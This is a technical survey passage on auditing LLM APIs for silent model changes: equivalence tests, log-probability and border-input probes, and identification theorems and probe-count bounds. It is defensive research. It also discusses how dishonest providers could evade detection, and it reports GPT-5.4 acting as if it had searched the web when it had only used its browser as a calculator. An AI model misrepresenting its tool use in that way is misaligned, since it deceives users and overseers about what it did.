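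The choice of tolerance needs a reason from outside the statistics. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight models with a tolerance of 5 points, chosen because 30 to 48 points separated those eight from another group. It also gave results for 3 and 7 points to show how much the results depended on the choice. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest tolerance its data would support and leaves readers to judge whether that is small enough. Reporting the smallest supported tolerance seems better when users have different needs.

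*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the idea from averages to whole distributions. Its null hypothesis is that the MMD, or a related measure, is at least as large as a chosen margin. The margin is hard to choose, but the distances Gao and colleagues measured provide a rough scale. On the Wikipedia prompts, one company's version of Llama-3 8B was an MMD of 0.03 from the original, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so a sensible margin would have to be well below 0.03. Even then, the result would cover only those prompts and only the differences the kernel is sensitive to.

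Some tests of difference have a tolerance too. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) feeds both models one prompt after another, scores the outputs for some behavior, and has a small neural network place imaginary bets on the scores. If the models differ by no more than the tolerance, the bets make no profit on average, and a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20. The tester can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20. If it hasn't reached 20, the tester has learned only that the evidence so far is weak.

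### One token in reply to "x"

All these procedures use ordinary prompts, and most of them need many samples. A tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed since last week can use far fewer samples by choosing probes that are sensitive to such changes. One such probe is the prompt "x", which Chauvin and colleagues sent to 189 endpoints.

Their method relies on log-probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return on request. A reply lists the 5 to 20 most likely tokens with their log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request, ten times in the main experiments, and averages. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ before and after a possible change, the test statistic is

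$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens in the replies. A permutation test then yields the p-value.

The TinyChange benchmark, built to compare this method with others, makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Each method is scored by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is larger when the original model is compared with an altered copy than when it is compared with itself. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, the Hamming test 0.670, and a test based on 100 algebra questions 0.878. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, testing an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with the Hamming test and $332 with the algebra questions. Lengthening the prompt to 33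 tokens raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change. After one step, ordinary fine-tuning had moved a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as far from the original as LoRA had, and LoRA needed 256 steps to get as far as ordinary fine-tuning got in one. But they used a very low learning rate, which kept each step small. Zhu and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate a hundred times higher, and their own test detected the change within the first pass through the data. The difficulty therefore probably comes from the small size of the update rather than from LoRA itself.

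### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints return text without log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the output text alone is very sensitive to changes in the model. They use the term "border inputs" for prompts after which two or more tokens share the highest logit.

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the logit of one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.001, the softmax multiplies the gap by a thousand, and the probability goes from 50% to 99.995%, so a few samples will reveal the change. If one token's logit had been higher by 1 from the start, that token would have appeared every time both before and after the update, and sampling at low temperature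 would not reveal the change.

The team proves a general version for small changes to the weights. Let $a_i$ be the rate at which the logit of token $i$ changes as the weights move in a given direction, and let $p$ be the distribution of the next token at temperature $T$. The quantity that decides how well the best possible test can do is a signal-to-noise ratio, which one can write as

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, \mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(a_i).$$

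If $k$ is the number of tokens that share the highest logit, then as $T$ approaches zero,

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 \to 0 \ \text{ if } k = 1, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}^2 \to \infty \ \text{ if } k \ge 2,$$

provided, in the second case, that the tied logits do not all move at the same rate. The authors call this a phase transition. With a single top token, the variance shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows. With a tie, the variance settles at a positive value and $1/T^2$ takes over.

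The team found many exact ties between top logits, although these should be very rare because logits are real numbers. It attributes them to rounding and to noise in how servers process requests. A tester can find them without access to the model's internals by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that don't always get the same first token. The test therefore uses the same kind of near-ties that made Yuan and colleagues' responses diverge between machines.

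On a version of TinyChange with nine models, five border inputs with three samples each gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Even at temperature 0, the Hamming test cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000, or 78% counting reasoning models that had to produce extra tokens first. An input that worked for one provider's copy of a model was more likely to work for another provider's copy, but no more likely to work for a different model. In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of them, in which it redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight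 Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

### Why an unrelated prompt can reveal a change

Fine-tuning can detectably change a model's output on text unrelated to the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and compared it with the original on Wikipedia text. After a single pass through the data, which took only 42 training steps, the Hamming test detected the difference more than half the time.

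Ordinary fine-tuning moves nearly all the weights a little, so almost every prompt falls in the divergence region if the tolerance is zero. Almost any probe will then work, so the tester should pick whichever is most sensitive and takes the least compute. But the same model's divergence region might be empty under a tolerance that a customer would find reasonable. These methods are sensitive because they detect shifts that are mostly too small for any user to notice.

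### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from log-probability tracking could result from either a new model or new hardware, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. When they contacted providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens in the reply changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. The researchers argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since it may affect the reproducibility of research. A company deciding whether to keep using a service needs more than an alarm, and should follow it with an equivalence test on its own task.

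Hardware noise can make a test report a difference between identical models. Zhu and colleagues compared models with themselves by running the same weights on two types of graphics processor. The Hamming test should have rejected equality in 5% of trials, but it did so in 14.2% for Llama and 13.8% for Mistral. Testers can measure such noise by first comparing the reference model with itself under realistic conditions.

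Frequent testing produces more false alarms. Testing 189 endpoints every hour with a 5% false-positive rate would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. For their long-term monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if the statistic was both high in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Noise is worst where a gateway or provider spreads the requests for one model name over several servers. A customer then receives a mixture of the servers' responses, and that mixture may change from hour to hour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that ordinary operations can change what an endpoint serves even when the provider has not substituted any model. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded the responses of its Claude models,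 affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak, and went undetected for weeks. If a tester takes all the reference samples on Monday morning and the candidate samples on Monday night, a change in the mixture looks the same as a change in the model. Spreading both sets of samples over the same hours avoids this when both services are still running. When the reference is an earlier state of the same endpoint, the tester needs a baseline long enough to include the endpoint's usual variation.

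Repeating each prompt only once also gives a poor estimate of noise. If a model refuses each of 100 borderline requests half the time, two runs will have similar refusal rates but will disagree on about 50 of the requests. Pooling many outputs averages out this variation but hides which prompts it came from.

### Probes that resemble ordinary requests

A dishonest provider that could recognize test requests might answer them with the genuine model and all other requests with a cheaper one. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues therefore uses prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each only once. Using real prompts also makes the results apply more directly to what users send.

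For each prompt, the tester gets one response from the endpoint and generates 100 responses from the reference model on a local machine. Each response then gets a score based on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood. (The score is the average logarithm of those positions.) Let $r$ be the share of the local responses that score lower than the endpoint's response, with ties broken at random. If the endpoint runs the reference model, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs something else, the values tend to bunch. The tester sorts the values from $n$ prompts, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$, and measures how unevenly they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

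$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( r_{(j)} - \frac{j - 1/2}{n} \right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send some fraction of requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over all fractions from 0 to 1. With 100 calls to the endpoint, the rank test's average power against a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the Hamming test. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, neither test exceeded 0.09, little better than the false-alarm rate. The rank test requires the reference model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models, and the team has not tried it against a provider that knows how it works.

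Both tests assume that the tester knows the settings an honest provider would use. *API-TAIL* drops that assumption and sets each test's threshold high enough that a range of legitimate temperatures, word-repetition penalties and default instructions does not trigger it. At those thresholds, with 200 requests, neither the rank test nor the Hamming test had any power against a provider that substituted 10% of responses. *API-TAIL* instead proposes estimating a single temperature from the whole batch of responses, then counting those that remain very improbable under the claimed model. An honest setting tends to shift all responses together, while a substitute model makes a few stand out. This method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints, and it detected a 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. But when the developer's own platform served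 the previous release of a Qwen model in place of the current one, the power on long responses never exceeded 0.07, even with a quarter of the responses replaced.

All of these tests need text, but *AgentProv* (2026) points out that services for AI agents increasingly return only a structured action, such as a tool call, which leaves little wording to compare.

### Changes confined to rare inputs

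The warfarin service would pass nearly every test in this section. Its weights have not changed, so its log-probabilities after "x" are the same as the reference's. Border inputs also fail to detect a difference, because the same weights produce the same tie.

Drawing prompts at random from ordinary traffic gives the tester at least a small chance of including one about warfarin, about 1% for the 100 prompts of a rank-based test. It also lets the tester put an upper bound on the divergence rate.

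If someone changed the model's behavior on warfarin by ordinary fine-tuning instead of routing, its response to "x" would probably also shift enough for a test to detect. The test would not show that the change involved warfarin, and it would work only if the tester had recorded the model's responses before the change.

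## When agreement on finitely many inputs settles every input

Two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line. Similarly, two polynomials of degree at most $n$ that agree at $n+1$ points agree everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most $n$ and can't have $n+1$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. This is the simplest case of identification, in which agreement on a finite probe set implies agreement on every input.

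The argument fails without the bound on the degree. Given any polynomial $f$ and any probes $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the polynomial

$$f(x) + (x - x_1)(x - x_2) \cdots (x - x_k)$$

agrees with $f$ on all the probes and nowhere else. A million matching points therefore settle nothing if the degree could be a million or more. For machines and neural networks, some other limit has to do the work of the degree.

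### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite-state machine is always in one of finitely many states, and each input symbol moves it to a next state and produces an output. Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can identify such a machine, because some different machine would always have given the same results. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, for example, a machine with enough extra states can count the inputs, match the original for the first 1,000, and give a different output on the next.

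Counting takes states, so a limit on their number rules such machines out. Tsun Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, considers a tester who knows a design with $n$ states and assumes that the machine built from it has at most $m$. Each test begins with inputs that lead to one of the design's states and usually take one transition from it. Then comes a string of up to $m - n$ further inputs, in case the machine has states that the design lacks, and finally a string that helps to tell the design's states apart. A machine that passes every test of this form is equivalent to the design. With $k$ possible input symbols, the number of tests is at most about

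$$n^2 \, k^{\,m-n+1}.$$

For a design with ten states and two input symbols, that is 200 tests if the machine has no extra states, about 205,000 if it may have ten, and about 210 million if it may have twenty. Exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case because the extra states can form a combination lock. The machine gives a wrong output only after one particular string of inputs, and nothing in its earlier outputs helps the tester guess that string.

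A language model with a fixed context window also has finitely many states if each text that fits in the window counts as a state. The number of states has more than 500,000 digits, so Chow's bound is useless here. The number of weights gives a much smaller limit, which is enough for some networks.

### Twice the number of parameters, plus one

The central theorem comes from work on cell signaling. Sontag shows in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification* that, for a system of equations with $r$ unknown constants, $2r+1$ randomly chosen experiments will distinguish any two settings of the constants that any experiment could distinguish. For example, in a model of an enzyme and its messenger RNA with five unknown constants, it is enough to measure the RNA at 11 random times. Some settings of the five constants produce exactly the same RNA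 curve, so no measurement of the RNA can separate them, but those settings are behaviorally equivalent.

The theorem requires the measured response to be an analytic function of the constants and the experimental conditions, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. An analytic function that is zero on any interval, however short, is zero everywhere, so changing an analytic function in only one place would make it no longer analytic.

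*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for neural networks. If an architecture has $q$ parameters and its output is analytic in the input and the parameters, then for almost every choice of $2q+1$ probes, any two parameter settings that give the same outputs on the probes give the same outputs on every input. Softmax and several common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and SiLU, are analytic.

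The number $2q+1$ comes from counting dimensions. Describing a pair of parameter settings takes $2q$ numbers, so the set of pairs that compute different functions has at most $2q$ dimensions. A random probe fails to separate only the pairs that give the same output on it. Giving the same output is one equation, so each probe lowers the dimension of the set of unseparated pairs by one. After $2q$ probes only isolated pairs can remain, and one more random probe separates those too.

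Sontag makes this precise by counting the combinations of a pair and a probe set that fails to separate it. If an input has $d$ coordinates, the inputs on which a given pair agrees form a set of dimension at most $d - 1$. For $N$ probes, the failing combinations therefore have dimension at most

$$2q + N(d-1) = Nd + 2q - N.$$

The space of all sets of $N$ probes has dimension $Nd$. When $N = 2q+1$, the sets that fail have dimension at most $Nd - 1$, so they have zero volume and a randomly chosen set avoids them with probability 1.

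The bound is nearly as low as it can be for analytic families in general. Sontag gives a case that needs all $2r+1$ experiments, and Sarangi and colleagues construct networks with sine activations for which $2q-2$ random probes fail with positive probability. Sontag also shows that for most settings, some choice of $r$ experiments is enough if the tester only wants to distinguish settings within a neighborhood of that one. The theorem doesn't give the size of the neighborhood, so it can't tell a tester whether a lightly fine-tuned copy falls inside it.

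Smoothness alone does not guarantee that a finite probe set can identify the members of a family, even when the family has only one parameter. In Sontag's counterexample, the response to input $u$ under parameter $x$ is zero unless $u$ is larger than $x$, and it rises from zero so gently that every derivative exists. Any finite probe set has a largest input. If that input is 100, parameters 101 and 103 both give zero on every probe, although their responses to input 102 differ.

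### A bump between the probes

ReLU networks fail in much the same way. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, the probes are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.41) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.45) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.49).$$

Up to $x = 0.41$ all three terms are zero. From $x = 0.49$ onward they are all active, and they cancel:

$$(x - 0.41) - 2(x - 0.45) + (x - 0.49) = 0.$$

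In between, $h$ rises to 0.04 at $x = 0.45$ and falls back to zero. It is zero on all eleven probes, and so is $25{,}000\,h$, which reaches 1,000 at $x = 0.45$. Adding these three neurons, scaled by 25,000, to a one-layer ReLU network gives a candidate that matches the original on every probe but differs from it by 1,000 at $x = 0.45$.

Adding probes narrows the gaps between them, but a narrower bump still fits. Sarangi and colleagues use such bump functions to prove that, for any finite probe set, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each that agree on every probe.

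A limit on the size of the weights would help a little. If the difference between two networks has a slope of at most $s$ and vanishes on probes 0.1 apart, it can't exceed $0.05s$ anywhere between them. But a grid with that spacing has $11^d$ points for $d$ input variables, or about $10^{104}$ points for 100 variables. Random probes can still support an approximate guarantee that allows the networks to differ on a small share of inputs.

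### Probes made for one reference

The impossibility result concerns a single probe set that has to work for every pair of networks. A tester usually has one particular reference, and that makes the task easier. Xia and Xu take a ReLU network with $m$ neurons in one layer and $d$ inputs, and assume that its neurons switch on along $m$ different hyperplanes. They construct a set of

$$(2m+2) \cdot m \cdot d$$

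points that separates this network from every other one with $m$ neurons, leaving aside networks that a smaller one could replace. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, the set has 202,000 points, compared with 1,201 parameters.

This guarantee is compatible with the bump example because a candidate of the same size needs all $m$ of its neurons to reproduce the reference's $m$ kinks, which leaves none to form a bump. A candidate with three more neurons could match the reference on all 202,000 points and still contain a bump. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the candidate's size, which a customer who can only query the model through an API has to take on trust.

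For sigmoid and tanh networks, Xia and Xu construct one fixed set that works for all networks of a given size. It has

$$\left( \binom{4m}{2}(d-1) + 1 \right) \cdot 2^{2m}$$

points, which for ten neurons and ten inputs is about 7.4 billion. By the theorem of Sarangi and colleagues, 243 random probes would do for the same networks. Xia and Xu say that their set is probably larger than necessary. Still, drawing probes that almost always work is evidently much easier than writing down a set that provably does.

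### Reading the hidden layers

A tester with white-box access can record what every layer computes on a probe, which greatly reduces the number of probes needed for fully connected networks. If the activation function $\sigma$ is analytic, is not a polynomial and never gives the same value for two different inputs, as with tanh, then Sarangi and colleagues need only one probe more than the width of the widest layer.

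The reason is that the tester can undo the network one layer at a time. Let $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ be the recorded values before and after layer $i$. Since $\sigma$ is invertible,

$$\sigma^{-1}(x_i) = W_i\, x_{i-1} + b_i,$$

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. A neuron with 1,000 incoming weights and a bias has 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 probes determine it, and the same 1,001 probes serve every neuron in every layer. With 1,000 probes one direction would remain free. A network with ten layers of this kind has about 10 million parameters, and by the general theorem it would need about 20 million probes if the tester saw only outputs.

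The theorem holds for almost every setting of the weights, but it can fail for a reference model in which pruning has silenced a neuron. To cover every setting, Sarangi and colleagues need $q + q_{\max} + 1$ probes, where $q_{\max}$ is the number of parameters in the largest layer. For the ten-layer network, that is still about 11 million.

ReLU networks gain less, and their guarantee remains approximate. When a neuron outputs zero on every probe, we learn only that its weighted sum was never positive on those probes. Attention layers are the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on others. For a stack of them, the bound is $d(2h+1)+1$ probes, where $d$ is the width and $h$ is the largest number of attention heads in a layer. With a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, the bound is 266,241 probes. The theorem covers stacks without the feed-forward layers and normalization that real transformers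 have.

These results are less useful for testing equivalence than they look. Anyone who can read every hidden layer of a candidate can normally read its weights too, and compare the files. The test is also stricter than behavioral equivalence, because two networks with the same neurons in a different order compute the same function but give different hidden-layer values.

### Recovering attention weights from queries

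Some recent methods go beyond telling networks apart and compute the weights from the outputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head that returns one number. Its parameters are a matrix $W$, which determines how much attention each token receives, and a vector $v$, which determines what each token contributes. The tester may send any sequence of vectors as tokens.

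A sequence of one token gives all the attention to that token, so $W$ has no effect and the output reveals $v$. With two tokens, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, which the tester can invert. Suppose tokens are single numbers, $W = 2$ and $v = 3$. The query (1) returns 3, which reveals $v$. For the query (2, 1), the head multiplies each token by $W$ and by the last token, which gives scores of 4 and 2. The first token receives a share $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$ of the attention, and the output is

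$$0.881 \times 6 + 0.119 \times 3 = 5.64.$$

Working backward, the tester subtracts 3, divides by 3 to get 0.881, and inverts the sigmoid to get 2, the difference between the scores, which here equals $W$. For tokens with $d$ coordinates, the same method takes $d^2 + d$ queries, one per parameter. If $W$ has low rank $r$, as it does when the head is much narrower than the model, a number of queries proportional to $rd$ is enough.

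With several heads, different weights can produce the same function. Two heads with the same $W$ always attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their vectors $v$ affects the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the individual weights cannot, in general, be recovered from queries. This doesn't matter for behavioral equivalence, because the weights that remain unknown don't affect any output.

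Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. They send one altered token followed by $n$ copies of another. After they subtract the output for a single copy, the response is

$$R(n) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{n + r_h},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads after merging and $c_h$ and $r_h$ depend on the weights of head $h$. The argument about polynomials now applies almost unchanged. If two functions of this form agree for $n = 1, \dots, 2H$, clearing the denominators from their difference leaves a polynomial of degree at most $2H - 1$ with $2H$ zeros, so the functions are identical.

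The whole procedure takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries. The tester can choose all of them before seeing any output, so they form a probe set in the ordinary sense. For eight heads and tokens with 128 coordinates, that is 524,273 queries for 132,096 parameters. Sontag's count would be about half that, but it comes without a method for computing the weights. Kim and Kim also prove that if two such models agree on all sequences of three tokens, they agree on sequences of every length.

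Both teams extend their methods to a single transformer layer with a ReLU network after the attention. They query each sequence $X$ and its negative $-X$, then subtract the outputs. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, the ReLU disappears and only the attention is left to solve for. Recovering the ReLU network too requires further assumptions. Neither method covers the dozens of stacked layers in a commercial model.

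### The theorems applied to a real language model

Meta's Llama models use SiLU activations and softmax, so in exact arithmetic they are analytic, and a copy with rounded weights is another setting of the same parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the theorem requires about 16 billion probes, which would take about six months at 1,000 probes per second. A large company could do this, but it is far too many probes for checking a routine update, and there are worse difficulties than the number of probes.

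One condition is that the probes have to be random vectors of real numbers, but an API accepts only tokens, each of which corresponds to one fixed vector. The prompts one can build from 128,256 tokens take up no volume in the space of all vector sequences, so a theorem about almost every choice of probes implies nothing about those prompts.

The outputs have to be exact too. The family of functions $a\,e^{-b(x-c)^2}$ has three parameters, so seven random probes identify any member. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $c = 0.45$, and the nearest probe is 0.05 away from $c$. The function's value there is $e^{-2500}$, or about $10^{-1086}$, so in theory the probe distinguishes it from a function that is zero everywhere. But the smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-324}$, so a computer would return zero. In practice, then, an analytic function can have a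 bump between the probes that they don't detect, just as a ReLU network can.

Experiments by Kim and Kim confirm that rounding matters at ordinary scales. With outputs computed to 180 digits, their method recovered every head in every trial, for models with up to 132,096 parameters. They then rounded only the outputs to 64 bits, or about 16 digits, and kept everything else precise. With tokens of three coordinates, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 trials for two heads, 1 of 100 for four heads, and none for eight. The eight-head model has 96 parameters.

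A single head tolerates error better. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that approximate outputs are enough if their error is at most about

$$\frac{\mu\,\varepsilon}{80\,B^2 d},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest nonzero entry of $v$ in absolute value, $B$ is a limit on the size of $W$, and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the tester wants. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.01, $B = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the permitted error is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. The 16-bit arithmetic in which providers commonly run models keeps about three digits. A tester who saw only sampled text and had to estimate a probability that precisely would need more than $10^{22}$ samples for each probe.

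The candidate must also belong to the family. The warfarin service does not, because its program switches abruptly from one model to another, and Sontag's theorem explicitly excludes switching of this kind. A tester would have to know that the provider had installed no such program before using the theorem to help show that the service matched its reference. Someone who already knows how the candidate was built can use these theorems to infer equivalence from agreement, but a suspicious customer usually doesn't know this.

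### When nothing short of every input will do

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, 1995) defines the teaching dimension, a measure of how many probes a class of functions requires. For each function in the class, take the smallest set of inputs and outputs that rules out all the others. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. For polynomials of degree at most $n$, it is $n+1$.

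At the other extreme is a class that contains the reference and, for every input, a copy that differs from the reference on that input alone. Only that input can rule out the copy, so the tester must try every input to rule out all the copies. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention a close relative of this class, the functions that single out one input, as a simple example of a class that no learner can learn efficiently from queries alone.

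It takes very little to build such a copy. Choose any prompt of 20 tokens, and for every other prompt of that length let $s$ be the number of positions at which it has the same token. The chosen prompt itself has $s = 20$. A neuron can compute $s$ as a weighted sum if the network receives each token as a row of zeros with a single 1, and then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 19)$$

is 1 for the chosen prompt and 0 for all the others. One spare neuron with freely chosen weights is thus enough to change a network's output on any one prompt and no other of the same length. If the candidate might contain such a neuron, only a probe set with all $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens can rule it out.

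## How much of an input distribution a probe set covers

A random probe set has almost no chance of containing the one prompt on which such a neuron changes the output. It can still put an upper bound on how often users will encounter a difference, because a difference common in use would probably have shown up in the probes.

Take two fixed models whose divergence rate is at least $\varepsilon$ under some distribution of inputs. A probe drawn from that distribution misses the divergence region with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so $n$ independent probes all miss it with probability at most

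$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

This is no more than $\delta$ once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If that many probes all agree, the tester can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that the divergence rate is below $\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so $n$ agreeing probes bound the rate at about $3/n$. With 3,000 agreeing probes the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 differing answers in a million queries. To rule out a divergence rate of one in 10,000, like that of the warfarin service in general traffic, a tester needs about 30,000 agreeing probes.

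The formula does not include the size of the models or the number of possible prompts, so 3,000 probes give the same bound whether prompts are 20 tokens long or 100,000.

If $k$ of the $n$ probes disagree, the upper bound is the rate at which so few disagreements would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For 4 disagreements in 1,000 probes, the solution is about 0.9%, more than twice the observed 0.4%.

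### What the probes have to be like

The probes have to come from the distribution of use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a developer can approximate that distribution. They cut off each of a set of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of various kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in real use after release. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 1.75, or 2.44 when the conversations came from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Traffic also shifts after release. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

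The simulation's worst error, which had little to do with the prompts, was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, and calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The input to a model that uses tools includes whatever the tools return, so a tester who samples only prompts has not sampled from the distribution of inputs the model receives in use.

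The probes also have to be independent. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 user messages from 100 long conversations, 30 from each, and the models differ either throughout a conversation or not at all. The tester has in effect drawn 100 probes, so full agreement bounds the disagreement rate at about 3% instead of 0.1%. Benchmarks that fill one template with many names or numbers have the same weakness.

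Finally, nobody may use the probes to build or choose the candidate. A candidate trained to reproduce the reference's answers to 3,000 known probes will agree on all of them, however it behaves on other inputs. Choosing a candidate by its probe results also makes the bound unreliable. If a vendor has 1,000 compressed copies, each with a divergence rate of 0.2%, each copy has a 0.25% chance of agreeing on all 3,000 probes. Two or three of them probably will, and the vendor can release one of these with a "95% confident" bound of 0.1%, half its true rate.

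A tester who knows how many candidates the vendor tried can correct for this. If there were $K$, the chance that any with a rate of at least $\varepsilon$ passes is at most $K e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 1,000 candidates and a bound of 0.1%, this requires about 9,900 probes. Drawing fresh probes after the vendor has chosen one copy requires fewer probes, because $K$ is then 1 again.

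### Carrying the bound to other traffic

A bound for one distribution says something about another if the two are not too different. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of the probes, $\pi'$ the new distribution, and $A$ the divergence region. If no input is more than $B$ times as likely under $\pi'$ as under $\pi$, then

$$\sum_{x \in A} \pi'(x) \le B \sum_{x \in A} \pi(x),$$

and the new divergence rate is at most $B$ times the old one.

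In the warfarin example, the drug was 200 times as common in the hospital pharmacy's requests as in general traffic, so $B$ is at least 200. If $B$ is exactly 200, then 3,000 agreeing probes from general traffic bound the pharmacy's disagreement rate at 20%. The true rate there is 2%, so the bound is correct but useless to the pharmacist. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 600,000 agreeing probes from general traffic, or 3,000 from the pharmacy's own requests.

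For whole prompts, $B$ is usually very large. If each token is up to 1.1 times as likely in the new traffic, given the tokens before it, a prompt of 100 tokens can be about 14,000 times as likely. No finite $B$ exists if the new traffic includes prompts that could never have occurred in the old, but a different bound still works. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $t$, the divergence rate rises by at most $t$. For example, if 2% of next month's requests are of an entirely new kind and the rest keep their old mix, a bound of 0.1% becomes about 2.1%. Almost all of that comes from the new requests, because the models might differ on every one of them.

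### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The correction for $K$ candidates fails when there are infinitely many candidates, such as when the weights can be any real numbers. A correction can instead use the number of different patterns of agreement and disagreement that the candidates can produce on a finite set of inputs.

The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of regions shatters a set of inputs if, for every subset, some region in the class contains that subset and none of the other inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, neither, or either one alone, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without also containing the middle one.

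Now let the class contain every divergence region that could arise between the models in question. A probe set is an $\varepsilon$-net for the class if it contains at least one input from every region with probability above $\varepsilon$. If the models agree on such a set, their divergence rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Sarangi and colleagues prove a lemma which implies that, for a class of VC dimension $D$, random probes form an $\varepsilon$-net with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

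$$n \ge \frac{6}{\varepsilon}\left(D \ln\frac{12e}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof introduces a second batch of $n$ probes. If the first batch misses some region with probability above $\varepsilon$, the second will usually contain at least $n\varepsilon/2$ points from it. Because the two batches are interchangeable, we can pool them and deal the probes out again at random. The chance that all of the region's points land in the second batch is then at most $2^{-n\varepsilon/2}$. There may be infinitely many regions, but they pick out at most $(2en/D)^D$ different subsets of the $2n$ pooled probes. The number of subsets grows only as a power of $n$, while the bound on the chance for each one shrinks exponentially, so with enough probes the sum of these chances is small.

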